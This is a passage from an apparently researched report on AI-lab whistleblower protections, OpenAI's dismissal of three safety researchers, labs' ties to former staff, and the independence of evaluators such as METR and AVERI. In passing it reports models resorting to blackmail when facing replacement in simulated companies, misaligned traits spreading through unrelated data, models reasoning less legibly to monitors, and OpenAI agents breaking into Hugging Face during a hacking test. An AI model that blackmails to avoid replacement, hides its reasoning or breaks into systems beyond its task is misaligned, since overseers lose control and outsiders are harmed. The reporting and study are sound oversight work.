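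She may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her or a colleague with the power to investigate. The developer may not punish her for reporting or use a contract to stop her. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

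SB 53 mentions employees but not former employees. Tessa might be able to challenge an exit agreement that barred her from contacting the attorney general, since she would have been an employee when she received it. Her position is much less certain if she first contacts the attorney general a year after leaving and her old lab responds by excluding her from a share sale. This part of SB 53 doesn't cover an engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents, even while she works at the lab, although California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports a breach of the law.

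The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect both current and former AI employees. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office, says restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage both groups from going to the government. The bill would cover reports of serious dangers to public safety as well as breaches of the law. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a worker could take such a report to Congress, the Justice Department or her boss, and if the company retaliated, she could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay.

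Twenty-two groups signed a letter backing the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But as of June 2026, LegisLetter showed no action on it since it was introduced and referred to a Senate committee on the same day. In August, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted federal law in its selective tracker of AI legislation, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

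British law already gives former workers some of this protection. It covers disclosures about dangers to health or safety even if no one has broken the law, and it voids any agreement that would prevent a protected disclosure. A former DeepMind researcher in London may therefore have a stronger legal position than a former OpenAI researcher in San Francisco, though British law sets much stricter conditions for disclosures to a newspaper than to a regulator.

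### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and alignment. They had earlier helped start a paper with researchers from several labs on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. These notes can reveal that a model is planning something its developers don't want. In the summer of 2026, researchers at several companies worried that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

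The dismissals followed a leak investigation. On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's security team then called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The team found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. Greenblatt had also worked on an outside investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Balesni said OpenAI's investigators had named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving the outlet confidential information.

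OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced a reply posted on 9 October, in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI also told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI didn't say publicly what the information was.

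The researchers deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They set out their accounts in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and made the letter public on 8 October.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for the outside investigation led by the evaluator METR. He said he was told verbally, without any details, that he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really dismissed because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

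Balesni had been trying to get companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He said he sent Greenblatt a proposal with the company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. He also said he had kept his managers informed and discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive.

OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email so that she could help with recruiting. She said that she asked the company to remove the access when she no longer needed it, that it didn't, and that she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes. According to her statement, OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email. But a spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company didn't have a problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI objected to.

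Korbak and Balesni acknowledge talking to Greenblatt, and OpenAI accepts that dealing with outside safety groups was part of some employees' work. The two sides disagree about what information the researchers exchanged with Greenblatt and whether the researchers followed the rules. Someone with permission to talk to an outsider can still break a rule about how to do it. OpenAI said it hadn't approved Signal for this purpose, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which may be true, but deleted messages can't show whether he shared a secret.

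Removing every secret from a safety proposal is also hard. If an OpenAI researcher urges the whole industry to avoid a certain design, a knowledgeable reader may guess that OpenAI is considering it, even if the document never mentions OpenAI's plans. Balesni could have removed every confidential detail in good faith and still alarmed a security team, though nothing public shows that this happened.

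OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish its evidence, but it doesn't explain why the researchers, by their account, never received a written explanation themselves. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with its concerns. OpenAI could have done so privately, though its lawyers might have advised against it.

The researchers can criticise OpenAI openly, which the exit papers of early 2024 would have made very costly, but they can't publish internal documents to clear their names. thezvi observed that most outsiders who discussed the dismissals believed the researchers, while OpenAI's staff stayed silent. Neither reaction is strong evidence, because the outsiders hadn't seen the messages, and the staff could have been afraid to speak or known something that outsiders didn't.

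Many of the outsiders also remembered April 2024, when, as Woo and Palazzolo reported, OpenAI dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The resemblance between the cases is a reason to ask OpenAI for a fuller explanation, but it doesn't establish what happened in 2026.

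Later statements have added little. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without describing it. It also quotes Balesni as saying that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation by tired people. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups, and wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

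### Contact between insiders and outside safety groups

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a stake in it, but the fear would be reasonable whichever side is right. An engineer who reads both statements still can't tell which act led to the three losing their jobs, so her safest course is to avoid outsiders. OpenAI disputes that contact itself is risky and says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

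The researchers had asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with such groups. Some rules came with a pilot programme, announced by OpenAI on 16 November, that brings four outside organisations into the company. One of them, Apollo Research, said it may discuss confidential matters only with authorised staff and that formal conversations must go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If other employees approach Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI says the assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet on the authorised list.

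Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions (thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). All three dismissed researchers objected to the terms, which they saw as a retreat from Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, so he has ties to both sides.

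Anthropic has set a similar limit on its most sensitive information. It told staff to share freely with METR, except in categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. That is a reasonable commercial precaution, but architecture was also central to the OpenAI dispute because it affects whether people can read a model's reasoning.

Clear rules protect an employee who follows them. If OpenAI has authorised her to speak to Apollo and has a record of the conversation, it can't easily accuse her later of using an improper channel. The rules also protect OpenAI from leaks by someone who mistakes a private chat for an audit. But they work badly for an engineer who thinks her own manager has hidden a failed test. She isn't authorised to speak to Apollo, and if she approaches Apollo anyway, it has to bring in OpenAI before they can discuss the test properly.

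If she works on safety incidents and the danger is serious enough, SB 53 protects her when she reports the failed test to the attorney general or to a manager with authority over her, even the manager she suspects of hiding it. It doesn't protect a report to Apollo, METR or Redwood, the evaluators OpenAI invited in to look for such failures, because none of them is a public authority or part of her company. The federal bill's list of recipients, as LegisLetter describes it, doesn't include them either.

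## How do labs keep working with people who have left?

AI labs keep working with some former employees by supporting their research, retaining them as advisers, investing in their companies or hiring them back. The terms are mostly private. A lab rarely has to publish what it pays an adviser, and a start-up can choose which of its investors to name.

Most of the known arrangements between labs and former staff are commercial. Labs have also paid for a good deal of published safety research by people they don't employ, but mainly through fellowships they set up for outside researchers rather than former staff.

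### Alumni schemes

Large consulting and law firms often run alumni schemes with reunions, job listings and directories, partly because people who leave may become clients. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have a formal alumni scheme, and it is unclear whether Google DeepMind does. A lab could hold an annual party or run a mailing list without telling the public, but there is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic reserves funding, model access or research support for former staff.

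OpenAI's Grove programme is open to outsiders, though it looks a little like an alumni programme. It is for technical people who want to start a company but may not have an idea yet, and it gives them advice from OpenAI's team, a group of peers and the chance to build things with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI (2026) presented it as the start of a long-term network.

Former staff have built an informal network. TechCrunch's list *The OpenAI mafia* covers 18 start-ups founded by OpenAI alumni. Some alumni became investors instead. Aliisa Rosenthal, OpenAI's first sales leader, said she would look for deals among founders who used to work there. Peter Deng, its former head of consumer products, has already found such deals as a partner at the venture firm Felicis.

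Former colleagues in this network fund one another's start-ups. The lab provides no money and has no say over what the start-ups publish, and the public learns about a deal when the founder or investor chooses to announce it. An investor who still owns shares in the lab can have a conflict of interest, though. Suppose he owns $5 million of those shares and puts $500,000 into a former colleague's model-testing company. If the company publishes a report that takes 2% off the lab's share price, he loses $100,000 on his shares, equal to a fifth of his investment in the company. He would have a reason to discourage the report even if nobody at the lab knew about that investment.

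### Fellowships for outside researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a fellowship that offers much of what a safety researcher might want from an alumni scheme, including money, computing power and regular contact with the lab's staff. Neither is specifically for former employees.

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April 2026 as a pilot for external researchers, engineers and practitioners. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support, a mentor at OpenAI and API credits (prepaid use of its models from their own software). They can't use OpenAI's internal systems. In return, OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or a dataset. The first fellowships run from September 2026 to February 2027, so it is too early to judge the results.

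Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in its Fellows Program since early 2025, and that over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. That makes at least 130 people, but probably far fewer papers, since several fellows may share one. Each fellowship lasts four months and provides a stipend and about $60,000 for computing, or about $15,000 a month.

Some of this research is clearly about safety. In one project, fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several labs resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or their goals clashed with the company's. Another group found that a model can pass on traits through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. They had a model that liked owls generate sequences of numbers, and a second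 model trained on those numbers came to like owls too. Misaligned behaviour spread the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data, but only if both models shared a base model.

Anthropic has also used fellows' work in its own products. One fellow developed a way to quickly block whole families of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) using only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made the method a key part of the protections on some of its models.

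Of the arrangements covered here, this one has the best record of published safety work. But Anthropic strongly influences what its fellows study. Its mentors propose projects that fit its research priorities, and the fellows choose among them and help shape the one they pick. A fellow could therefore be free to publish everything she finds but never be able to study a question that Anthropic would rather avoid. The aim is to produce public work, but neither lab said in its announcement who decides whether a paper is published if the lab objects.

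Over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. For a fellow who wants to do the same, the four months are also a long job interview, and her mentor's opinion counts for a lot. Many others took safety jobs elsewhere. If one of them joins a third-party evaluator and tests Anthropic's models, her tie to the company is similar to a former employee's, because she has taken its money, has friends there and may want to work there one day. An evaluator that asks recruits only about previous employers could miss this tie.

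### OpenAI's offer to Miles Brundage

The best-documented offer of support to a departing safety researcher is the one OpenAI made to Miles Brundage in October 2024. He had worked there for more than six years and, as senior adviser on AGI readiness, advised its executives and board on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. His teams had started OpenAI's programme for outsiders to probe its models for weaknesses and led the work on its first few system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release.

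Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted to do policy research and advocacy from outside the industry. OpenAI reviewed what its researchers published, and he could no longer write about everything he thought important. He didn't object to such reviews in principle, and had helped write several versions of the rules. He also wanted to be less biased, since he found it hard to be impartial about people he worked with every day. He thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake.

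When Brundage left OpenAI, he planned to start or join a non-profit, and OpenAI offered to provide "funding, API credits, and early model access". The company assured him it wouldn't review the new group's work before publication. Brundage was grateful but hadn't decided whether to accept, because he thought the support might "compromise the reality and/or perception of independence". He planned to decide with his future colleagues, weighing any loss of independence against the research the support would make possible.

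Brundage later founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI labs. The public record does not make clear whether he accepted any part of OpenAI's offer.

The three kinds of support would create different degrees of dependence. Suppose a lab offers a new non-profit a $300,000 grant, $100,000 of API credits and early access to its models. If the non-profit's budget is $2 million a year, the grant and credits would cover a fifth of its costs. If the lab later withdrew them, the non-profit could look for another donor and buy credits at the normal price. But nobody else could supply the early access, and without it the non-profit would have to test each model after release, too late to influence the decision to launch. Early access could therefore give the lab more influence than the $400,000 would, though it might cost the lab very little.

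How much influence a lab has over former employees depends on the work they do. Brundage planned to write about policy. He expected to lose some inside knowledge of the latest research, but he thought there was plenty of public information to support his arguments. He could therefore have turned down early access with much less harm to his work than a testing group could.

The promise not to review Brundage's work was valuable because publication review was one of the reasons he left. A funder that can review a paper can also delay it or ask for changes. Even without that right, a funder can decline to renew its support, and Brundage didn't say how long the offer would last. Several years of funding paid in advance would have left him much freer than a grant that OpenAI reconsidered every year.

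Brundage didn't mention any conditions, so it isn't clear what OpenAI would have got in return. It might have hoped for useful research and early warning of problems. It would probably also have gained some credibility from supporting an independent critic, a benefit a company can get even from a completely honest one.

Brundage was unusually open about this, announcing an offer before deciding whether to take it. He also thanked the people who had commented on drafts of his post, including Sam Altman and David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's safety reports and resigned two years later. A sceptical reader might wonder whether their comments softened the post. In it, Brundage recommended working at OpenAI to many people, but he also wrote plainly that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

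He didn't think everyone should leave. He thought some kinds of policy research are better done outside a lab, but that this is less often true of technical work on safety and security. If he is right, the people who most need a lab's models and systems have the strongest reason to stay, and those who leave to do technical work will find it hardest to refuse the lab's help.

### Advisers and contractors

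A lab can also keep a former employee on as an adviser. Fidji Simo joined OpenAI in mid-2025 to run its applications business and became one of Altman's top deputies. She moved to a part-time advisory role in July 2026 after three months of medical leave (NDTV's *OpenAI's Number 2 Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On health*). *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the move.

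The reason for Simo's change of role is public, but her hours, her pay and what happens to her shares are not. She ran products, so her new role has little to do with safety research.

Former staff can earn a lot for a little advisory work, because some companies let an adviser's shares keep vesting. Tessa, the hypothetical researcher from earlier, left halfway through a four-year grant, with 2,000 shares still unvested. Suppose her old lab kept her on as an adviser for one day a month and let those shares vest on the original schedule. She would receive 1,000 shares a year, worth $400,000 at the current price, for 12 days' work. If her main job were at an evaluator, she could lose more by annoying the lab than she earned from that job.

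A lab might have a good reason to hire a former employee as a consultant. If she built its test for hacking ability, she is probably the best person to explain an odd result or notice that a later change has broken the test. A few days of her time would cost less than building a new test. But the lab would expect her to keep what she learned confidential, so she would know more about its safety work than other outsiders and be less free to publish it. Paying her a fixed daily fee would get the lab the same help without giving her a new stake in its share price.

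There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of a safety researcher who left a frontier lab and stayed on as an adviser or contractor. Joshua Achiam and Johannes Heidecke, two senior people with safety roles, left OpenAI in July 2026. Achiam had taken over some of Brundage's projects. Heidecke was the head of Safety Systems and left while the company was merging its safety teams with its research division. Expansión's article on the departures described Simo's new advisory role but mentioned no continuing role for either of them.

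A lack of public announcements is weak evidence that labs rarely keep working with people who have left. A lab may announce that a famous executive will become an adviser, but it has little reason to announce that a former engineer is doing three weeks of contract work. If that engineer later evaluates the lab's models, the public will probably learn about the contract only if she or the lab mentions it.

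### Companies founded by former staff

People from the large AI companies often found new research labs, or "neolabs". The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised a combined $23 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Ilya Sutskever's SSI has raised a reported $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia.

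Fewer than 35% of the neolabs (at most ten) had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. Neither figure measures safety research, since a lab can publish code that has nothing to do with safety. SSI says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, meaning a safe AI that surpasses people at most things, but a company can have that aim without publishing anything that helps others make their models safer.

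The count also doesn't show how many neolabs took money from a founder's old employer. Mirendil, a start-up founded by two former Anthropic researchers to apply AI to fields such as biology and materials science, was negotiating to raise $175 million at a $1 billion valuation. The venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins were reportedly leading the round (The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research*). The article doesn't mention any investment by Anthropic.

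#### Periodic Labs and OpenAI

When Liam Fedus, OpenAI's vice president of research, announced in March 2025 that he was leaving to work on AI for science, he said that OpenAI intended to "invest in and partner with" his new venture. He founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a former Google DeepMind researcher, to use AI to study materials and perhaps discover new ones. While the company was seeking $200 million, PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Vets' Periodic Labs Seeks $200 Million Investment* reported that a source still expected OpenAI to take part.

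Periodic's founders confirmed to TechCrunch that OpenAI never invested in the company, and Fedus declined to say why (*Top OpenAI, Google Brain researchers set off a $300M VC frenzy*). They didn't need the money, since venture capitalists were so eager to back them that one wrote the company a love letter. It is unclear whether OpenAI and Periodic worked together in some other way.

OpenAI's investment in Fedus's company fell through, but the first investor was Peter Deng, a friend from Fedus's time at OpenAI. The two had worked together there before Deng left for Felicis at the start of 2025. Deng writes in *Building a New Way to Do Science* that he texted Fedus as soon as he heard about the company, went for a walk with him and promised on the spot to write the first cheque.

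Periodic is a commercial science company, so its funding has little direct bearing on AI safety. But its case shows that a well-known researcher with a promising product can manage without his old employer's money. A small group that tests models for dangerous abilities has fewer possible funders, so it would find a similar offer harder to refuse.

#### Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire's work is closer to safety. The company researches interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. This research could help reveal whether a model is hiding something. Goodfire also sells its methods through a platform called Ember.

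Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, but the founders didn't come from Anthropic, so this is not an example of a lab funding its own former staff. The chief executive, Eric Ho, had co-founded RippleMatch, according to Work-Bench, one of Goodfire's investors. Dan Balsam had been his head of AI there, and the third founder, Tom McGrath, had co-founded an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. *Goodfire has secured $50 million in Series A funding* (Gülen, 2025) describes a team with people from organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

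Anthropic joined Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. According to AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest*, it contributed $1 million, or 2% of the total, through the Anthology Fund, a $100 million fund that Anthropic launched with the venture firm Menlo Ventures. But Menlo, which led the round, wrote in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* that the fund had backed Goodfire at an earlier stage and that this round was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Menlo was in a better position to know, and Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* also lists Anthropic by name among the investors.

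A stake of this size gives Anthropic little control over what Goodfire publishes. Menlo took a board seat, but there is no report that Anthropic did. Anthropic's support may have been worth more to Goodfire as an endorsement than as money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Goodfire's field "a critical foundation for the responsible development of powerful AI", a remark Goodfire could use to attract customers and researchers. Goodfire later raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* doesn't list Anthropic among the investors, but the list is incomplete.

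OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand why the company's AI had caused security breaches, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times (The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*). Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire (The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*). The two companies discussed an acquisition or a partnership, but neither is known to have gone ahead.

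Talks like these can create a conflict of interest even if they fail. Suppose a Goodfire researcher owned shares worth $500,000 at the $1.25 billion valuation. A sale at $5 billion would have made them worth about $2 million. If OpenAI had asked her during the talks to explain why its agents had misbehaved, she would have risked losing a $1.5 million gain by displeasing the company, whether or not she had ever worked there. Nothing suggests that the talks affected Goodfire's research, but outsiders didn't know about them and so couldn't take them into account.

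Goodfire's work may well make models safer, and Anthropic helped pay for it. Goodfire is also a business whose investors expect a return, so its work can be both safety research and commercial. Those labels are less useful for judging its independence than knowing which labs are its investors, customers or possible buyers, and whether it is free to publish results they wouldn't like.

### Hiring people back

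In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, who had followed Mira Murati to her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. Zoph and Metz had co-founded the company with her, and Schoenholz was on the founding team. Five people left Thinking Machines that week, and four of them went to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*.

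The two companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati told her staff that she had dismissed him for poor performance and for talking to competitors. Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on 12 January that he was thinking of leaving, and that she had fired him two days later. Simo also said that OpenAI didn't share the concerns about his conduct (Mint's *Battle for AI talent heats up*). Zoph didn't comment publicly.

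Simo said that the hirings had been "in the works for several weeks", as The Decoder also reported in *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines*. By Simo's account, OpenAI was arranging to rehire people while they still worked for a competitor, Thinking Machines, where Zoph was chief technology officer. Customers and investors who relied on his judgement during those weeks had no way of knowing about the plans.

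Money was probably a major reason for the moves. Fortune (2026) reported that neolabs can't afford to offer many people the cash packages of the largest companies, which run from the high six figures into seven. A source told the magazine that most of the departures from Thinking Machines were over money. Third-party evaluators, many of them non-profits, can pay even less.

The same incentives would apply to someone evaluating OpenAI's safety, though none of these people was doing that. Suppose the lab would pay Owen, the auditor from the first section, $1 million a year to come back, while his peers earn about $200,000. If he thinks a harsh report would cut his chance of an offer from 20% to 10%, the report's expected cost to him is 10% of the extra $800,000, or $80,000 for each year he would have stayed. Over two years that is $160,000, slightly more than the $150,000 he stood to lose on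 his shares. He could avoid the loss on his shares by selling them, but the expected loss from the job offer would remain.

The harsh report could also improve his chances. Labs need people who can find faults in their models, and an evaluator who finds one that the lab's own testers missed has shown he can do that. Labs do hire from evaluators, as when Balesni moved from Apollo to OpenAI. If Owen expects the lab to reward good testing, the prospect of a job might make him more thorough, or tempt him to exaggerate a minor flaw to show his skill. He may not know which the lab would prefer, and people outside the lab are even less likely to.

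Almost anyone with Owen's skills could imagine working at a lab again, so an evaluator that ruled out everyone who might return would have almost nobody to hire. The conflict is more serious once he and the lab have begun to discuss a role. He then has a specific salary to lose, and the people whose work he is judging may be deciding whether to hire him. His employer could move him to another audit, but only if he discloses the talks, and he may not want to because he will still need his current job if they fall through.

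## Can former staff assess their old employer independently?

Former lab staff founded or joined several of the organisations that now check AI labs' safety claims. These organisations have exposed serious failures, but they usually see only what a lab agrees to show them, and they rely on that lab to invite them back.

### Evaluators and standard-setters with former lab staff

Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the non-profit METR. It studies AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) and whether their developers could lose control of them. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's non-profit, and announced in December 2023 that it was becoming a separate organisation, according to METR's *Updates*. Tom Cunningham, another former OpenAI employee, is on METR's technical staff.

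METR says that it hasn't accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations that frontier lab employees make or direct. As worded, the ban wouldn't cover former employees who still own shares in their lab. METR does accept free access to models and large amounts of free tokens, the units in which labs measure model use. It uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a lab that withdrew them would disrupt that work as well as METR's next report on the lab.

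METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and, in its reports on companies, to disclose any that remain. The summary of this policy on its website doesn't mention staff shareholdings. Barnes has said she would have sold her OpenAI equity sooner, but there were few chances to sell and the company didn't let her donate it. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of it instead. If Tessa made the same pledge for her $800,000 stake, a 1% fall in the share price would cost her $1,600 instead of $8,000.

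METR also labels its assessments to show whether the company took part. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments up to September 2026, 19 labelled "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". Those three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. Every listed assessment of an American lab therefore involved the lab's cooperation.

AVERI, the non-profit that Miles Brundage co-founded after leaving OpenAI, mostly tries to get others to audit the labs. Brundage said he expected accounting and testing firms or new start-ups to do the work, Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). But AVERI does run pilot projects. Google DeepMind took part in one that kept the evaluator's test questions hidden from Google, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight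 and Governance* (2026).

AVERI accepts API credits from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it credits (Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*). Unlike METR, it takes donations from current lab employees as well as former ones. It says these donors are non-executives and that no donor provides most of its money. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. It is unclear whether AVERI limits what its staff may own, or whether Brundage still has any OpenAI equity.

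AVERI staff also helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, and AVERI endorsed an Illinois law that will require large developers to commission outside audits from 2028. A biased standard could do more harm than a biased test because it could weaken every audit that follows it, not just one report. But anyone can read a published standard and object to a lenient clause, while few people can inspect the records behind a test.

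Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, is involved in Guidelight AI Standards, and Sampura Research includes former Google researchers. It is unclear what rules either group has on accepting money or free model access from labs, or on staff owning shares in them. Share ownership would be a greater concern at Sampura, because Alphabet is publicly traded and anyone there who still owns vested Alphabet stock has chosen not to sell it.

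Apollo Research, the evaluator that Mikita Balesni helped start before he joined OpenAI, asks labs to pay market rates for evaluations and recuses staff who have a financial interest in the lab, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). A paid evaluator can lose income by annoying a lab, a risk METR doesn't face. But a fee is easy to disclose and compare with the evaluator's budget, whereas the value of early access to a model is much harder to quantify.

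### What inside experience adds

A former employee knows which records to ask for. Suppose Owen, the auditor from the first section, used to fill in his old lab's log of safety tests that staff stopped early. The lab still keeps the log but never mentions it in public reports, so an outsider wouldn't know to ask for it, but Owen would. If he is working inside the lab, he can request the log without revealing a secret, since the lab already knows what it contains.

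He can also understand what he finds. Kahn notes that auditing AI takes a mix of technical and governance knowledge that few people have, and that AI companies often lure those people away with high pay.

Labs may also be more willing to share confidential information with people they already trust. This is a weaker argument for hiring former staff, because an organisation can earn trust through its procedures. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes background checks and training in which new staff practise answering awkward questions. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

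Brundage proposes addressing the shortage of auditors by combining people with different backgrounds. A team might include someone from an audit firm, a cybersecurity tester, a researcher from a safety non-profit and perhaps an academic. Owen could then tell his colleagues where to look, and someone with no ties to the lab could judge how serious the findings were.

### How ties can distort an assessment

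A badly designed test at Owen's old lab may be the work of a friend. He might accept her explanation more readily than a stranger's, or play down her mistake to protect her job. She might also tell him about a problem she would hide from a stranger. Readers of his report couldn't tell whether the friendship had made it more lenient or better informed.

Any evaluator may go easy on a lab to keep access to its models, whether or not the evaluator employs former staff of that lab, and the motive need not be selfish. An evaluator who believes their testing could stop a dangerous release may tone down a criticism so that the lab lets them test its next model. That might be the right choice for public safety, but readers would still get a less candid report.

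Access also limits what evaluators can say between reports. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on labs. They may point out that a lab's published safety policy lacks a certain component. Outside official communications, they should avoid saying that no lab has a model close to being able to do a certain task, because that could reveal what they have seen. The rule is sensible, but if a lab executive makes a misleading claim about an unreleased model, the outsiders who know most about the model may be unable to correct the claim.

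Shared assumptions are harder to spot than financial ties. METR prototyped a system in which developers strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable. Many labs later adopted policies based on this idea, and METR has advised labs on those policies. When METR judges safeguards designed under such a policy, it is partly judging its own idea. Someone who accepts the approach may carefully check whether a model has crossed a threshold without asking whether the lab should have built the model.

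These assumptions can also make evaluators too alarmed. METR's mission centres on the danger that humanity loses control of AI. A reader who doubts that danger might suspect its researchers of mistaking a fault in a model's behaviour for a plan. Hiring people who had never worked at a lab wouldn't necessarily solve this, since many of them would come from the same small field of AI safety.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

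In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders examine what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took part as a METR contractor. METR now lists Greenblatt among its staff. The three published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

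The case shows what happens when an evaluator founded by a former employee depends on the lab for its evidence. None of the three appears to have worked at OpenAI, so the case can't show how former employees behave when they return to assess old colleagues.

#### The records

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit at the end of July, but invited them back twice in August to fill gaps they had pointed out in their drafts.

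On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. If OpenAI hadn't asked them back a second time, they would have seen only about a fifth of those transcripts.

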